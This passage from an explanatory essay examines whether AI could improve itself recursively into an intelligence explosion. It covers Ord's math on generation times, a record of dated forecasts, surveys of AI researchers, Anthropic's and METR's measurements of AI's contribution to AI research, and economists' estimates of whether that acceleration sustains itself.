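He calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who discussed how a runner can complete infinitely many steps. The requirement on gains is easy to meet. Adding the same amount in every generation is enough, and so is adding a half, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, because that sum also grows without limit. The requirement on time is much harder to meet, and even enormous gains cannot make up for failing it.

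Ord illustrates this with two extreme processes. In the first, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each generation multiplies capability by 2 to the power of the current capability. If the times are in years and capability starts at 1, it exceeds 10^600 soon after the second year. But the times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. In the second, the times shrink slightly faster, as 1 divided by n^1.01 for generation n, and each generation adds only 1/n to capability. Those times add up to about 100.6 years, at which point capability becomes infinite, even though it is only a little over 500 at year 100.

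In the continuous equation with A^r, all faster-than-exponential growth leads to a singularity. Kurzweil's A log A falls in the narrow gap between exponential growth and a singularity, because it grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at any finite time. With discrete steps, this kind of growth is the usual case. Capability can grow faster and faster as long as each generation makes larger proportional gains, but it can become infinite only if the generation time also shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

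Doubling time can shrink toward zero while generation time stays the same, so it can't be used in place of generation time. In the example with yearly steps, capability doubles almost eleven times during the fifth year, or about once every five weeks, but each generation still takes a year. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require AI companies to report how long their loops take, especially for the main stages of training.

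His result also corrects an argument in Eth and Davidson's paper. They wrote that if each training run can be somewhat faster than the last, the runs could eventually approach zero duration. Getting shorter every time is not enough. Runs of 60, 45, 37.5 and 33.75 days are each shorter than the one before, but if they continue in this way they will never take less than 30 days. Even runs that do approach zero may shrink too slowly for a singularity. (Eth and Davidson do not claim that developers could really go on shortening them for ever.)

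### What would stop the growth

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing technology may take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite the program that organises its work, but that program is a small part of what makes the system capable, and the gains from rewriting it would soon run out if everything else stayed the same.

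If generation times reach a minimum and each generation still improves by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, though much faster than before. Ord describes a plausible sequence. Human research first produces ordinary exponential growth. As AI systems take over, generation times fall and growth speeds up, until it settles into a new exponential at machine speed. Finally, growth slows as capability nears a ceiling. The chip example with a three-month minimum goes through the two middle stages.

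The ceiling could be almost anywhere. There may be a limit to how well any mind can reason, but silicon chips or neural networks might reach their limits long before that. AI systems might also lack data about things that people have never written down. An explosion could therefore end with machines far above human level or only moderately above it, and the equations don't show which is more likely.

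Some measures, however, could reach infinity without anything strange happening. If a machine goes from failing once in ten tasks to once in a thousand, the average number of tasks between failures rises from 10 to 1,000. If it stops failing altogether, the average becomes infinite, but the machine has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks. Ord compares this with the mathematical singularity that physicists once found at the event horizon of a black hole. That singularity turned out to come from their choice of coordinates.

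AI research could also become dangerously fast without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast, the world would have to deal with a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the growth curve never changed.

A limited record also cannot show whether growth is heading for a singularity. Suppose capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. Under the equation with A^r, this pattern would imply that r was above 1 and that capability would become infinite at a finite date. But if the growth rate simply kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would stay finite for ever. A measured return above 1 is some evidence that an explosion is possible, and a lower one is some evidence against it. Either could change later, because the outcome depends on how gains and generation times behave at levels of capability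 that nobody has yet observed.

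## What forecasts, surveys and measurements show so far

People have predicted when superhuman machines would arrive since the 1950s, and some of those predictions can now be checked. Researchers and companies have recently begun to measure how much AI contributes to its own development. These measurements are better evidence about Good's argument than any predicted date.

### The record of dated forecasts

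| Forecaster | What he expected | Date | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 1978, then more likely than not by 2000 | Failed |
| Moravec | A supercomputer with the brain's computing power | 2010 | Met early |
| Moravec | Machines as intelligent as people | About 2040 | Open |
| Vinge | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | The brain's computing power for $1,000 | About 2020 | Failed |
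| Kurzweil | A machine that passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

The dates Good predicted for an ultraintelligent machine have passed without one. He did better with the vaguest forecast in his 1958 lecture, that people would develop a "really useful" artificial brain within a hundred years. Many users of today's AI would say they already have one.

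In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain performs about ten trillion operations a second, and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010. Supercomputers passed that figure in the early 2000s, as he had forecast, but none could think like a person. In *Robot* (1999), he raised his estimate of the brain's power and expected machines to match human intelligence around 2040.

In 1993, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023 with no sign that anyone had them. His wider forecast runs to 2030, about four years from now.

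Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by around 2020. A popular graphics card that year cost $699 and performed about 3 × 10^13 ordinary calculations per second, so its performance per dollar was less than 1/200 of what he predicted. The gap is smaller, but still there, if we count the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 looks more likely to come true. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted by text for five minutes with a person and with the language model GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's bet on the date with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor has much stricter rules, including two-hour interviews. Even a win for Kurzweil would be weak evidence for Good's argument, because a machine can imitate a person in conversation without being able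 to design a better machine.

A missed date counts against the forecaster, but how much depends on the odds he gave. Suppose Good put the chance of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 at 60 per cent, and a sceptic put it at 5 per cent. No such machine was built, and Good had given that outcome a 40 per cent chance while the sceptic had given it 95 per cent. This one miss is therefore only modest evidence against Good. It favours the sceptic by a factor of about 2.4, or 3.8 decibans in the units that Turing and Good used at Bletchley Park.

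Dates matter more to some arguments than to others. Good's claim about the explosion itself has no date, but it would be seriously weakened if machines became clearly better than people at designing AI and progress did not speed up over the following years. Kurzweil derives his dates from his curves, so his case is directly weakened when progress falls behind one of them.

Clark's forecast, also reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), is that an AI system will probably train its own successor by the end of 2028. That would be part of the loop itself, but the hard part is making the successor more powerful. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Conitzer describes asking an ordinary AI service to train as large a language model as it could. It did so from one prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several and tested them, apparently with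 some success. But the new model was far weaker than the one that had trained it, largely because so little computing power was available.

### What AI researchers think

Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about this argument in the first round of the field's best-known survey, published in 2017. The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Of those who answered, 12 per cent thought the argument "quite likely" to be broadly correct, 17 per cent "likely", 21 per cent "about even", 24 per cent "unlikely" and 26 per cent "quite unlikely".

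Opinion had hardly changed by the 2023 round, although AI had improved enormously. A little over half of respondents gave the argument about even odds or better, compared with half in the first round. Someone who expected progress to become five times faster, or to take ten years to become ten times faster, should have rejected the argument as worded, even if they agreed with Good. The 2023 round also took place before AI systems could do much programming without help.

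*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

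Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a machine can easily produce many of both.

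Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work. The academics were more divided, and several thought this would require a conceptual breakthrough. Participants explained the split in different ways. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be false. Some academics said that raising the subject could make colleagues think they were cranks, while more sceptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies.

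The split between academics and company researchers has exceptions. One professor told the interviewers that he saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, while a researcher at a leading company expected gradual change and said it was already happening.

The sample can't show how common any of these opinions is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues found many of them through papers on the subject or personal recommendations. They also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort the participants' positions for their charts, although some participants worked at the leading companies, which include Anthropic. Their definition of an intelligence explosion may also have made the answers less clear. It described each generation of AI as arriving faster than the last but called the result "exponential growth", when generations that keep getting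 shorter and better would produce faster-than-exponential growth.

### What would count as the loop working

Researchers who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define the term differently. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill found that some people use it for any feedback in which AI's abilities help to improve AI further. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that needs no people.

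Conitzer ran into the same problem in October 2026, at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. His working group was supposed to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, but soon realised that it needed a clearer definition of the term. If the term includes AI doing some of the steps and greatly speeding up the whole process while people do the rest, he thinks that "already seems true today".

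The important question for Good's argument is whether the speed-up itself keeps growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems are enough to make AI progress faster and faster, even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power for training stay the same.

Suppose a company's software doubles in efficiency every year, until a new AI assistant makes its researchers twice as productive. The software might then double every six months. If later assistants are no more helpful, the pace will stay there at best, and it will probably fall as the easy ideas run out. Good's loop requires more than this single speedup: the better software has to produce assistants that make research three times as fast, then five times, with the same staff and chips.

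### AI already helps with AI research

Most of the detailed figures about AI's contribution come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, according to Scientific American. Anthropic collected them from its own staff and systems, and outsiders can't check them. It also sells the model whose work it is measuring. But it states several of the figures' weaknesses, some in the footnotes.

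In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that the company could trace to Claude and does not measure their difficulty or importance.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that code, the other 20 per cent would still be 1.6 times what the typical engineer merged per day in 2024. People probably did not type all of that, and the company notes that the lines it could not trace to Claude include automatically generated code.

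In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research employees how their output with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the trial is a good reason to distrust such estimates. In another survey, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers more generally reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times.

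Anthropic also asks each new model to make the same code run as fast as possible. The code trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This is stronger evidence than a poll, because every attempt starts from the same code and the speed is measured. But the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training.

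The company also tried a more open problem, how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between what the weak supervisor achieved alone and what the strong model achieved when people gave it correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A team of AI agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

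AI seems to be worse at choosing the next step than at carrying it out. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 in 51 per cent of cases, and those from Mythos Preview in 64 per cent.

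The person had chosen badly at those moments. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models beat the human choice only about 20 per cent of the time. An AI that catches some of a researcher's mistakes is very useful, but the second test suggests that the models would often have spoiled good work if they had been in charge.

### Has progress sped up?

A common measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic reports that this horizon has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. It describes these as tasks that models can "reliably" complete, though a 50 per cent success rate is not reliable in the ordinary sense. It adds that the trend looks the same at an 80 per cent success rate.

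Anthropic illustrates the trend with three of its own models. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could handle software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could handle tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks that take twelve hours. That is about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. Three models are too few to show that progress slowed, but they don't show it speeding up either, so the evidence for acceleration is the comparison with the older trend.

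One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 named a 40-hour horizon as a milestone and guessed that it was about five doublings away. By June 2026 METR had measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, fewer than two doublings from that milestone. This was close to the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks, so the measure may become less informative just when people most want to know whether growth is still speeding up.

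Even a clear acceleration wouldn't show that AI had caused it. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the leading companies' staff grew two- or threefold each year from 2023 to 2025, and that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Companies have also introduced new methods, such as training models to reason step by step before they answer. But growth in the computing power used to train the largest models can't alone explain why the horizon started to double more quickly, because that power has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010.

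### Does the process sustain itself?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement. He wrote that experiments designed to produce it gave modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people had produced every major design of 2023 to 2025. He was writing in November 2025, before most of Anthropic's figures existed, but none of those figures contradicts his central point because they measure how much AI helps people, not whether that help keeps compounding.

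His evidence of diminishing returns is weaker, because it relies on a multiple-choice test called MMLU, where gains have to shrink as models approach 100 per cent, however quickly they are improving at other things. He points out that yearly gains on the test fell from 16.1 points to 3.6, while yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the loop directly. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

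return to research × gain in research productivity per point of capability × points of capability gained from better software > 1

They chose a value for the return to research by comparing two growth rates. Estimates suggest that AI software efficiency and total research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return at 1, meaning that doubling research effort eventually doubles software efficiency. Eth and Davidson tried to estimate the same quantity.

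They measured capability with an index from Epoch that combines the results of many tests. They put the effect of better software at about 6.5 on this scale, which means that doubling the software's efficiency adds about four and a half points. The remaining number, the gain in AI research productivity from each extra point of capability, must then be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

They estimated from companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers that the real figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.59, so Yudkowsky's chain reaction would die out. If the figure stayed at 9 per cent, AI would more than double the effect of people's contributions to research, but progress would still depend on companies adding more people and computers.

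The paper describes the calculation as very rough, and small changes reverse the answer. It cites one estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year across the whole training process, instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. Another estimate, of 2.5-fold a year for the main stage of training the largest models, would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent.

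The 9 per cent is just as uncertain, because it depends on what people count as productivity. Gains of 9 per cent a point would make research about 3.6 times as productive over a fifteen-point rise on Epoch's index, and gains of 15 per cent would make it about eight times as productive. Anthropic's employees estimated that AI had increased their output fourfold, while the amount of code they merged rose eightfold. The loop is too weak if their estimate is right, but close to the threshold if lines of code count as research output. Cunningham and colleagues also see ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

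Any acceleration might also be temporary. If AI can improve only some of the steps in training, the others will become bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad described. Some steps also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Anthropic's timed task is the kind of narrow optimisation in which AI already does best, so the large gains on it may be a poor guide to progress in the parts of research that later limit the pace. In that case, the software could improve faster and faster for a while without AI becoming much better at most other work.

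*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. The essay accepts that models will become central to AI development, but argues that as a company adds agents and computing power, it loses or repeats a larger share of their work. Anthropic has already met friction of one kind, as its engineers now merge so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and staff have far more new ideas than they can pursue. AI can do some of the reviewing, and the company estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

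In their July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill considered bottlenecks in data, computing power and experiments. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and concluded that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They meant this as a statement of how little anyone knows, not as a forecast.

AI companies could answer some of the open questions. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI systems to do research, one of the figures the economists most need. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by its internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but the economists still did not know how that compared with its spending on researchers and experiments. The best test would be to give research teams random amounts of computing power and staff and compare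 their progress. That would be expensive, so the economists suggest that companies could start by asking their research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both.
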